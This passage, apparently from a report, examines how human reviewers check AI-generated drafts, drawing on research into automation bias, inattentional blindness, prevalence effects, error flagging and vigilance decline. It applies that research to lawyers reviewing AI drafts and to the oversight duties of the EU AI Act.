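General scepticism about AI did not protect the students. When asked whether they would let AI grade, the teachers averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they corrected less of a harsh error when they thought it came from an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) also found that an AI label did not make messages less persuasive to the 1,601 Americans in their experiment. Those readers were not looking for errors, so the result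 is only loosely relevant to review.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the teacher study, emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks. The effect was statistically significant in those groups and not in their counterparts, but Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the estimates overlap, so an employer should not choose reviewers on this basis. In the same article, Rigissa Megalokonomou says it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and recommends training people to recognise when their judgement is likely to fail. Her experiment tested neither warnings nor training. The third Deusto experiment is better evidence that warnings alone are not enough.

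### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that grades students or screens job applicants. A law firm's drafting tool would probably fall outside this category. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly and override it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they are prone to automation bias.

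These duties will apply later than the EU first planned. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

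Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a notice like the one in their experiments. Their results suggest that such a notice could nearly halve the number of wrong suggestions people accept or make almost no difference, even in a task that people can do almost perfectly without AI help.

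The awareness that Article 14 describes also differs from what the Deusto warnings gave, because it concerns the overseers' own weakness rather than the AI's mistakes. In the nearest test, Kosovicheva and colleagues warned people that they tend to miss rare hazards, but the warning did not noticeably reduce the effect. Such a warning might work better on someone who can act on it. The people watching road clips had a third of a second to look, but a lawyer who knows that she tends to trust fluent drafts can decide to open every citation before she reads the argument. She will do this only if her firm allows time for it, though.

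## Telling reviewers which kinds of error to expect

A firm may know what kinds of mistake its AI system makes even if it has never measured how often it makes them. It could tell its lawyers, for example, that the system sometimes invents cases, which gives them something specific to look for. A lawyer told this will probably look up every case in a draft about a rent dispute. She may then approve the draft because all the cases are real, even though it leaves out a statutory exception that decides the dispute.

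### Looking for one thing and missing another

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. To test whether this happens to experts too, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it.

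According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla appeared on five images close to a nodule, and the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those images. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of the 20 who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark, so radiologists looking for small, bright nodules had little reason to notice it. More time might not have helped them much if they had spent it looking for more nodules.

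Drew thinks instructions to professional searchers deserve care because, as he told NPR, what we tell people to look for partly determines what they see (Spiegel, 2013). His experiment makes this claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because every radiologist had the same task. A second group, told to report anything unusual, would have shown how much the instruction mattered. The gorilla was also medically irrelevant, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes other studies in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

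An experiment with written reports comes closer to the lawyer's work. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to write down any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained a sentence that did not belong there. For 44 of the doctors, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 (75%) noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal result from a test of how the pupils react to light, which a scan of bones cannot show. It appeared between two findings about bones, and only 10 (22%) noticed it.

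Most errors in AI drafts are more like the eye examination than the television quote, because they are in the right style and on roughly the right subject. The 22% figure may be too low, though, because the doctors were looking for abnormalities in patients, and some may have noticed a normal eye result without thinking it worth writing down. When Kates and colleagues tried out the materials, readers easily found the inserted text once someone asked them to look for it. Doctors who noticed the text did not always act on it, and only one mentioned contacting the radiology department.

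An omitted exception is harder to notice than a misplaced sentence because nothing on the page shows it. To catch the omission, the lawyer must already know the exception or read the statute, and a briefing about invented cases gives her no reason to read it.

### Stopping after the first error

Finding one error in a draft may make a reviewer less likely to find others. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites research showing that radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others. Researchers call these misses "satisfaction of search" errors, a name that suggests the reader feels satisfied after finding something and stops looking. A reader might also keep looking, but mainly for the same kind of error. For example, a lawyer who finds an invented case on page 2 might spend the rest of the review looking mainly for other invented cases.

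A firm that counts only how many wrong drafts its reviewers send back would not detect this problem. Suppose that each wrong draft contains two errors, and that a lawyer who reads to the end has an independent 70% chance of finding each. She will find 70% of all errors, and at least one error in 91% of the drafts. If she stops at the first error she finds, she will still send back 91% of the drafts but catch only 46% of the errors. She has another chance to find the second error if she reviews the whole corrected draft, but if she only confirms that someone has fixed the first, the second will probably reach the court.

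### Common and rare kinds of error

An AI system makes some kinds of error more often than others, and the common kinds can draw attention away from the rare ones. In the baggage game, players caught most of the common forbidden items and missed most of the very rare ones. In the two experiments in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rarer targets more often than common ones, whether or not the targets were threatening. If the same is true of text, a firm can't count on reviewers to notice a rare error just because it is dangerous.

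Some neglect of rare errors is efficient, however. Suppose that a lawyer has ten minutes to search for two kinds of error, A and B, and that each needs a separate search. Under Lijo's search formula, if κ (the average time needed to find an error) is the same for both kinds and a share *a* of all errors is of kind A, she misses the fewest errors when

V_A − V_B = κ ln[a / (1 − a)]

At that point, another minute is equally likely to reveal an error of either kind. If κ is 5 minutes and 80% of errors are of kind A, she should spend about 8.5 minutes on A and 1.5 on B. She then catches 82% of A errors but only 26% of B errors. Overall, she catches 71% of all errors, compared with 63% if she divides her time equally.

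But this assumes that both kinds of error do the same harm. If a missed B error does four times as much harm as a missed A error, the lawyer should divide her time equally between the two kinds. If she went by frequency alone, she would spend too little time on B.

### When reviewers widen the definition of an error

The frequency of errors can also change what people count as an error. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue half of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other students, the share stayed at 50%, and their judgements did not change.

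Further experiments showed how hard it was to prevent this. The students' idea of blue still widened when:

- Levari and colleagues told them beforehand that blue dots would become less common;
- the share of blue dots fell suddenly;
- the instructions asked them to judge the same colour the same way throughout;
- the five most consistent students could also earn $10.

The effect was somewhat smaller when students had a chance of winning a prize, but the instruction alone did not reduce it. When blue dots became more common, the students counted fewer shades as blue.

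The experiment closest to document review used 240 written proposals for scientific studies. Participants decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry out each study. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

These results seem to contradict the prevalence effect, in which people become less willing to report a doubtful case when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) resolved much of the conflict by having the same people judge coloured dots with and without feedback. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. With feedback, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue after the drop, consistent with the prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either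 condition, so the difference came from their criterion, meaning how readily they called a dot blue.

Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers can make people suspect that they are overlooking things. Lyu and colleagues point out that someone with feedback can also see which mistakes she makes. If she recognises 90% of blue dots and wrongly calls 10% of the others blue, she makes five misses and five false alarms when 50 of 100 dots are blue. When only 10 are blue, she makes one miss and nine false alarms, so she has good reason to say "blue" less often.

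Feedback can also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, people who started with the feedback condition kept their definition strict after the feedback stopped.

The widening seems to be weaker in medical tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) analysed how 25 novices and 21 medical professionals identified abnormal white blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups raised their criterion for calling a cell abnormal if they had feedback, though the professionals raised it less. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesions, also found only a weak, non-significant widening without feedback.

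One possible reason is that these tasks have a clearer standard. People can disagree about where blue begins, but whether a cell is abnormal is not just a matter of opinion. Knowing that a target is rare can also keep people strict without feedback, as it may have done for the radiologists in the clinic. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment in which Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common, because they didn't say how much less common.

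When errors become rare, a lawyer is more likely to widen a vague category of error, such as "misleading summary", than a precise one, such as "invented case". Suppose an improved AI system produces 20 seriously misleading summaries in 1,000 drafts, down from 100, while another 200 summaries are still slightly loose but acceptable. A lawyer catches all the misleading summaries in both periods. If the share of loose ones she sends back rises from 10% to 40%, her reports fall only from 120 to 100. The firm might conclude that the system had hardly improved, and she would have less time to look for omitted exceptions.

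A briefing could reduce this risk by giving examples of summaries just inside and just outside the category. The dot experiments suggest that simply asking reviewers to be consistent would help little.

### Minor and major fabrications

People also find some fabrications much harder to recognise than others. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured this with answers from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of 18 answers to general questions on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Six answers were correct, six contained a minor fabrication and six a major one. In one example, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the minor fabrication changed it to pale violet and the major one changed it to neon green. For about half of the participants, every answer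 came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fabrications detected | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrications detected | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

Nahar and colleagues counted a fabrication as detected if the participant rated the answer 1 or 2. Picking ratings at random would detect 40% of fabrications, so participants did worse than chance on minor ones and, on average, leaned slightly toward believing them. The warning helped people detect both kinds of fabrication and did not lower their ratings of correct answers, so it does not seem to have made them suspicious of everything. But it did not make them less likely to "like" or "share" fabricated answers.

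These percentages may not apply to ordinary AI output. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, far more than most reviewers would see, and the researchers had prompted the model to make things up. The warning was also general, so we can't tell from the experiment whether describing minor fabrications would have helped people find them or made them miss something else. Even people who saw the warning missed 68% of the minor fabrications, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

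Many briefings would probably call such errors "hallucinations", but the word is ambiguous. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They propose keeping the term for confident errors, which give the reader no cue to check, and treating answers that admit uncertainty as a separate category. They argue that as models admit uncertainty more often, the remaining errors are mostly confident. If so, a briefing that taught lawyers to look for hesitant wording would direct them away from most errors.

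Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors by whether the model ever gives the right answer when someone rephrases the question. This matters to a lawyer who checks a draft by asking the model again in other words. If the model can give the right answer, she may get it and notice that it contradicts the draft. If it can't, every new answer will be wrong too, and she may take their agreement as confirmation. A briefing should therefore tell her where to check a claim as well as what to look for.

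### When a briefing increases total misses

A briefing can help reviewers catch more of one kind of error and still leave the firm worse off. Suppose a lawyer catches half of the invented citations and half of the omitted exceptions in AI drafts. After a briefing about invented citations, she catches 80% of those but only 35% of the omitted exceptions. (These rates are hypothetical.) If *a* is the share of errors that are invented citations, the share of all errors that she misses changes by

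0.15(1 − a) − 0.30a

This is negative only if invented citations make up more than a third of the errors, and a negative value means that she misses fewer errors overall. The last two columns of the table show the harm if a missed exception counts as four units and a missed citation as one.

| Invented citations as a share of errors | Misses per 100 errors, no briefing | Misses per 100 errors, briefing | Harm, no briefing | Harm, briefing |
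|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 56 | 170 | 212 |
| 50% | 50 | 42.5 | 125 | 140 |
| 80% | 50 | 29 | 80 | 68 |

When the two kinds of error are equally common, the briefing reduces misses but increases total harm. In general, if a missed exception does k times as much harm as a missed citation, the briefing reduces total harm only when *a* is greater than k / (k + 2). The threshold is two-thirds when k is 4 and five-sixths when k is 10.

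The firm also needs to know the true mix of errors, and the briefing can distort its evidence. Suppose only 25% of errors are invented citations. Before the briefing, the lawyer catches half of each kind of error, so invented citations also make up 25% of the errors she catches. Afterwards, out of every 100 errors, she catches 20 invented citations and about 26 omitted exceptions, so invented citations make up 43% of the errors she catches. The firm might mistake this for their share of all errors, see that it is above the one-third threshold, and conclude that the briefing helped, even though her misses have risen from 50 to about 54 per 100 errors. To avoid this mistake, someone would have to recheck a random sample of drafts for every kind of error, including drafts that the lawyer approved.

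How much a briefing lowers hits on other kinds of error depends partly on how much time the reviewer has. Under the search formula, if both kinds of error take equally long to find, raising hits on citations from 50% to 80% takes 2.3 times as much searching, which is more time than the lawyer originally spent on both kinds together. Without extra time, the briefing can produce this gain only if it also makes her search more efficient, for instance because she goes straight to a legal database. If it does, or if the firm allows more time, her hits on omitted exceptions need not fall at all.

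### Checklists

A checklist can direct a reviewer to several kinds of error instead of one. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of how radiologists read mammograms, recommends checklists or structured reporting templates, along with a consistent search strategy, to reduce lapses of attention. This is advice, not an experimental result. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists already use such search routines. They train to find abnormalities other than the one a scan was ordered to check for, such as a lung nodule in someone with suspected pneumonia, and some have specific strategies for this.

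Checklists seem most promising for omissions, which a lawyer is unlikely to find just by reading the draft. An item such as "List the exceptions in the statute and mark where the draft deals with each" requires her to consult the statute and write an answer that someone else can check. She could easily tick an item such as "Exceptions considered" without doing either.

A lawyer who goes through the draft separately for each item is also less likely to stop when she finds her first error. But each search takes time. If she has ten minutes for two searches and κ is 5 minutes for each, she can catch 63% of each kind of error. If she divides the same ten minutes among five such searches, she can catch only 33% of each kind. A firm that adds items without allowing more time may therefore have its reviewers check for more kinds of error but catch a smaller share of each.

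The list should therefore favour the errors that do the most total harm, based on how often they occur and how much harm each one does. It should also include an open question, such as whether anything else in the draft seems wrong, because the list's author may not have thought of every kind of error. That question may work better at the start, before the other items direct the lawyer's attention, but this is a guess that a firm would have to test. The firm should revise the list when it changes AI systems. If the new system rarely invents cases but often omits exceptions, a checklist written for the old system will direct lawyers to the errors they are now least likely to find.

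## Marking individual outputs as doubtful or safe

An overall error rate gives a reviewer the same expectation for every draft, but flagging some drafts changes what the reviewer expects of both the flagged drafts and the rest. If a law firm's software marks about one draft in seven as doubtful, the firm's lawyer will expect more errors in those drafts and fewer in the others.

### Acting on flags and relaxing without them

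Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The table compares three imaginary checkers that differ in how readily they flag a draft.

| Checker | Wrong drafts flagged | Correct drafts flagged | Error rate in flagged drafts | Error rate in unflagged drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-warns | 48 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| In between | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Misses many | 25 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 71% | 2.6% |

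A flag invites the lawyer to act, for instance by opening every citation, and the absence of a flag invites her to relax. (Researchers who study alarms often call these responses compliance and reliance.)

The checker that over-warns is wrong in about ten of every eleven flags, so after a few weeks the user may dismiss them all, including the 48 that are right. The checker that misses many errors raises flags that nearly always deserve attention, but it leaves half of the wrong drafts unflagged. If the user doesn't know this, she relaxes over unflagged drafts and passes the errors. Once she finds out, she can no longer relax over those drafts, and the software saves her little time.

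She is much more likely to find out about the false flags than about the missed errors. Whenever she investigates a false flag, she sees that the draft was fine, but someone will find an error in an unflagged draft only if they check that draft.

It is sensible to check unflagged drafts somewhat less carefully. With the costs in Lijo's example, a reviewer using the middle checker should spend 17.8 minutes on each flagged draft and 1.6 on each unflagged one, an average of 3.7 minutes per draft, compared with 8.9 without flags. However, 0.85% of all drafts would go out with an error with or without flags, and when flags are used, more than four in five of those drafts would be unflagged. As with a more accurate AI system, the flags save her time but reduce escaped errors only if the error rate in unflagged drafts falls below 0.85%.

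### Cancers that the software did not mark

For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues compared people who read mammograms with and without such software. When the software had missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it. These cancers were evidently hard to see, since most readers missed them even without the software, but that can't explain why readers using it did worse.

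One possible explanation is that marks drawn on an image pull attention away from the rest of it. Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a message beside the mammogram. In four experiments, 152 people at the University of Warwick, none of them medical experts, each judged 300 mammograms, of which 30 contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so cancer was present in 18% of flagged images and 5% of unflagged ones. Participants knew only that the aid would sometimes be wrong.

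The flag read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Unflagged images had no message in two of the experiments and an all-clear ("Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely") in the other two.

Overall, people missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones, and they raised more false alarms on flagged normal images than on unflagged ones. The gap in misses was wider when unflagged images had an all-clear than when they had no message, and wider when the flag's wording was "present" rather than "likely". Even so, people missed the fewest cancers overall when flagged images were marked "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message, and their false alarms did not differ measurably from those in the other versions.

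The firmer wording is less clearly helpful than leaving out the all-clear. In one experiment, people missed more of the cancers labelled "likely" than of the cancers with no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no group that worked without an aid, so their experiments can't show whether even the best version helped.

"Cancer Absent" was also a stronger claim than the aid could support, because one in 19 images with that message contained a cancer. A green tick on an AI draft could do similar harm. Unless a firm knows that very few ticked drafts are wrong, it would probably do better to mark only doubtful drafts.

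Many radiologists first read a mammogram without the aid, then switch it on and look again. According to Patterson and Kunar, readers in the laboratory detected cancers better this way than when they saw the aid's marks from the start. A lawyer could also finish her own review before seeing any flags, though the flags would then save her no time. Patterson and Kunar also advise against giving unflagged cases to less experienced staff, who may depend more on the aid and so miss more of the cancers it did not flag.

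Professional readers using current software show a similar effect. In July 2026, the journal *Radiology* published a study from the University of Nottingham in which ten mammography readers judged the same cases twice. They worked without AI the first time, and six weeks later they used a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, including 28 in which the AI was wrong:

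| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on the 14 cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| False alarms on the 14 normal cases that the AI flagged | 79% | 61% |

The fall in hits, 32 percentage points, is equivalent to four or five of the 14 cancers. Eye-tracking suggested that readers also searched these images less actively, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that search effort fell when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But fixations fell by only about 6%, while hits nearly halved. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided not to report it because the AI had not marked it, which would mean that their criterion had risen. (Fixations also became slightly shorter, but AuntMinnie links this to the missed cancers and Hall to the false flags.)

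The second row of the table is more surprising, because false flags should increase false alarms, as they did at Warwick. The scores may explain the difference. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly reported something without AI, but only two did so with it. Readers who were already worried may have found such low scores reassuring. If so, a low score can make readers less suspicious even when the software displays it as a warning.

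These effects would probably differ in size in a clinic. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, and the readers had little experience with AI. Everyone also did the AI round second, so practice or a change of habits could account for some of the difference.

The researchers suggest that software makers focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, but that they avoid adding more marks. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. These aims conflict within any one system, because the usual way to catch more cancers is to lower the threshold for marking, which also adds marks. In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on local cases. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may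 not notice when a software update makes it worse.

### When people give AI too little weight

Other experiments suggest that people often follow AI less than they should. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true. Each statement came with an AI estimate, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the probability that it was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements given a 90% probability were true. Participants could search the web before giving their own probability, and they learned the right answer afterwards.

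If the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, someone who always sides with the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A person who properly combines the AI's probability with her own knowledge can't do worse than that on average. But when the AI was confident, participants were right significantly less often than if they had always sided with it.

To see how this can happen, let L be the strength of a person's own evidence, expressed as how many times more likely she would be to find it if the statement were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the statement is true:

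odds = [*x* / (1 − *x*)] × L

Suppose the AI gives a 95% probability that a statement is true, or odds of 19 to 1, and a user's own search turns up evidence that is three times as likely if the statement is false. The correct odds are then 19 to 3, so the statement is probably true. If she treats her evidence as ten times stronger than it is, the odds become 19 to 30 and she answers "false". She would also answer "false" if she judged her evidence correctly but treated the AI's 95% as 70%.

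In the fact-checking experiment, almost all of the problem came from participants overrating their own evidence. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and others (2023) attributed the problem to underrating the AI, and found that for some cases radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might help people who underrate it, but people who overrate themselves need to see their own record.

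Although participants gave the AI's answers too little weight, its confident predictions still led them to put less effort into checking. This made their own evidence only slightly less accurate.

This fits with the mammography results, partly because the two kinds of study count different cases. Suppose the AI is 95% confident about each of 1,000 statements and is right about 950 of them. A reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Judged only on the AI's errors, she seems too trusting, because she accepted 30 of the 50. But she also rejected 95 right answers, so she is correct on 875 statements, when copying the AI would have given her 950. The Nottingham result for missed cancers is like the count of the AI's errors alone, and the fact-checking result is like the count of all the statements.

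The other reason is that people decide how hard to look before they weigh what they have found. A radiologist who stops searching before she sees a cancer has not formed an opinion about it that she could trust too much. A fact-checker, however, nearly always has some hunch about a statement and may stick to it even after a hurried search.

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out how to divide the statements between people and the AI, then tested the main options on participants. The best policy let the AI decide whenever it was confident and left the uncertain statements to people. Showing people the AI's estimates for those uncertain statements barely helped. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimates clearly helped, and showing them as three broad levels worked about as well as showing exact probabilities.

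They also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

A law firm should be careful about copying this policy. It treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, which they probably aren't for a legal brief. It also requires calibrated scores, which the firm can produce only if it has a record of the scores given to past drafts and knows which of those drafts were wrong. If the firm relies on the errors its lawyers reported, the scores will make the drafts look safer than they are.

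### Explanations, sources and stated doubts

Readers may judge how far to trust a language model's answer by whether it expresses uncertainty, links to sources or contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an invented model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation and whether they linked to sources.

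Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. This is a problem for reviewers because language models' answers include explanations by default.

Sources had a better effect than explanations. They increased acceptance of right answers, though by less, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But they can't help much if nobody opens them, and in one earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, people rarely clicked on the links. Like explanations, sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. Citations under an AI draft may therefore reassure a lawyer who hasn't opened any of them. The links also may not support the draft. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

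Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. A contradiction is a useful flag because readers can notice it without looking anything up. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, so most lacked this flag and the result depends on very few questions. Those questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways, because the study used contradictions that the AI systems had happened to produce.

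Researchers have tried highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer and adding phrases that express doubt. Kim and colleagues summarize this work as showing that some kinds of uncertainty information help people decide when to rely on a model, but others don't. Even a helpful kind creates the same problem as any other flag. If an answer cites ten cases and includes "I'm not certain" next to two of them, the lawyer will naturally look those two up first. She may then accept the other eight because they have no such warning, even if one of them is invented.

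### AI checkers as a source of flags

A firm could also have a second AI system check each draft and flag possible errors. Researchers have tested such checkers mostly on scientific papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers and proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes it overlooked, which is easier to do with planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors to test whether models can both identify and locate the errors in a paper. A reviewer can check a flag on one sentence much faster than a warning about a whole document.

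According to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* (2026), from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, tested 15 language models on manuscripts with planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half. Human reviewers had found 27%.

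The human figure comes from a much older experiment. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested which errors 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* caught and whether training helped. The reviewers did not know that anyone had planted errors, and nobody had asked them to list every flaw. A reviewer who found one fatal problem could recommend rejection and stop there, which is normally all a journal needs. Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who worked on *FLAWS*, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop looking. The models could also draw on later reporting guidelines, some of which were not yet in general use in 2008.

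Memory is a less likely explanation for the models' success. Their training data might have included the 2008 material, but the best result was even higher, up to 99%, on 58 trials published in 2026. Most of those trials appeared after the models' training ended, and the models had no internet access during the test.

Hit rates also leave out false alarms. GeekWeek reports that the models flagged errors in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted one. Some of these could be real flaws, since published papers contain mistakes. But without the same figure for the human reviewers, we can't compare how well people and models distinguished flawed work from sound work. Part of the gap in hit rates could come from the models using a lower criterion for flagging an error.

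Suppose a checker of this quality worked equally well on legal drafts, flagging 96% of wrong drafts and 20% of correct ones. At an error rate of 1%, it would flag about 208 drafts in 1,000, of which fewer than ten would be wrong. Each of the other 792 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. Under Lijo's formula, the lawyer should leave those unchecked and spend about 8.5 minutes on each flagged draft. She would then miss about two errors per 1,000 drafts, compared with more than eight if she had no flags and chose the best checking time for a 1% error rate.

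This works only if she keeps investigating the flags. About 20 of every 21 would be false, so she would be tempted to dismiss them, as with the checker that over-warns, and clearing them could become as automatic as approving repeated requests. A checker that quoted the doubtful sentence next to the source passage would help, because she could clear most false flags in seconds.

The checker also seems unlikely to work as well on legal drafts. A faulty randomisation procedure is visible in the manuscript, but the checker would have to search a legal database to detect an invented case. If the same model writes and checks the drafts, it may repeat its own mistakes.

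The firm should therefore test the unflagged drafts before it lets lawyers skip checking them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of the unflagged drafts are wrong, it would have to recheck about 350 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors.

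## Setting the length and pace of review sessions

A firm whose lawyers check AI drafts must decide how long the lawyers should review before stopping or switching tasks. Shorter sessions might limit the vigilance decrement, which is the fall in detection as a session goes on. Whether they would do so in document review depends partly on what causes the decrement.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a blank clock face for two hours. A single hand moved around it in small, equal steps and occasionally made a larger jump, which the viewers had to report. Detections fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour, then declined more gradually over the remaining 90 minutes.

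Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the fall. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a firm shouldn't expect much from a notice asking its lawyers to concentrate.

Checking a brief differs from watching the clock because an invented citation stays on the page. A lawyer who notices that her mind has drifted can reread the paragraph, but she may not notice. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which people whose minds wandered while reading understood less of the text and reacted less to its difficulties.

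### Three explanations for the decline

Some researchers think monitoring is hard work that depletes attention, so tired observers become worse at telling signals from everything else. Others think observers become worse because monitoring demands too little of them. Gouraud and colleagues write that minds wander more when a task is easy, long or monotonous, and cite estimates that people spend 24% to 60% of their time mind wandering. Someone whose attention has wandered can miss even an obvious signal.

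In the explanation closest to the prevalence effect, observers start out expecting too many signals and raise their criterion as they learn how rare signals are. This change is consistent with the formula for the best criterion.

| Explanation | False alarms during the session | Misses of obvious signals | Decline is steepest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Rise | Stay rare | The task is fast and demanding |
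| Wandering attention | Fall | Become more common | The task is easy and dull |
| Rising criterion | Fall | Stay rare | Signals are rarer than people expected |

Two of these explanations do not easily account for the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. The call gave observers no information about how rare the signals were, and answering it was not much of a rest, but it could well have stopped their minds from wandering. The criterion may also rise for reasons other than expectation. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the view that changes in motivation and effort make observers more cautious about reporting a signal.

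### How much of the decline is lost sensitivity

Two experiments published in 1963 had opposite results on whether observers' sensitivity (d′) falls during a session. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that sensitivity stayed the same while observers raised their criterion for reporting a signal. However, hits did not fall in their experiment, so there was strictly no decrement in detection to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell, even when observers knew how the signals were distributed and had to choose between alternatives, which made their readiness to report irrelevant. This is evidence against a rising criterion as the whole explanation, but lapses of attention could still have lowered d′, since an observer who isn't looking can only guess.

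Klein and Feltmate explain that some early researchers tried to reconcile such results by suggesting that a rising criterion accounts for most of the decline when items come slowly, and that lost sensitivity matters more when they come fast.

Many of the older results are hard to interpret because, as *Beyond detection rate* points out, a higher criterion looks the same as lower sensitivity when observers already raise almost no false alarms. Suppose a lawyer's true d′ stays at 4 all day, but her criterion rises and her hit rate falls from 70% to 50%. Her false-alarm rate then falls from about 0.03% to 0.003%. If she sees 50 wrong and 950 correct drafts both before and after the change, she will most likely raise no false alarms in either period. With the usual correction for zero counts, her measured d′ would then fall from 3.8 to 3.3.

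Thomson, Besner and Smilek used this argument in 2016 to challenge the evidence for lost sensitivity. Fraulini (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that Thomson and colleagues' analyses did not capture how changes in criterion and sensitivity can appear in signal detection theory.

Newer studies avoid much of the problem by varying how strong the signals are. A firm could do something similar by grading summaries according to how far they overstate a ruling, then plotting how often a lawyer reports each grade. If *x* is the degree of overstatement, a common model of the curve is

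P(report) = g + (1 − g − λ) × F[(x − m) / s]

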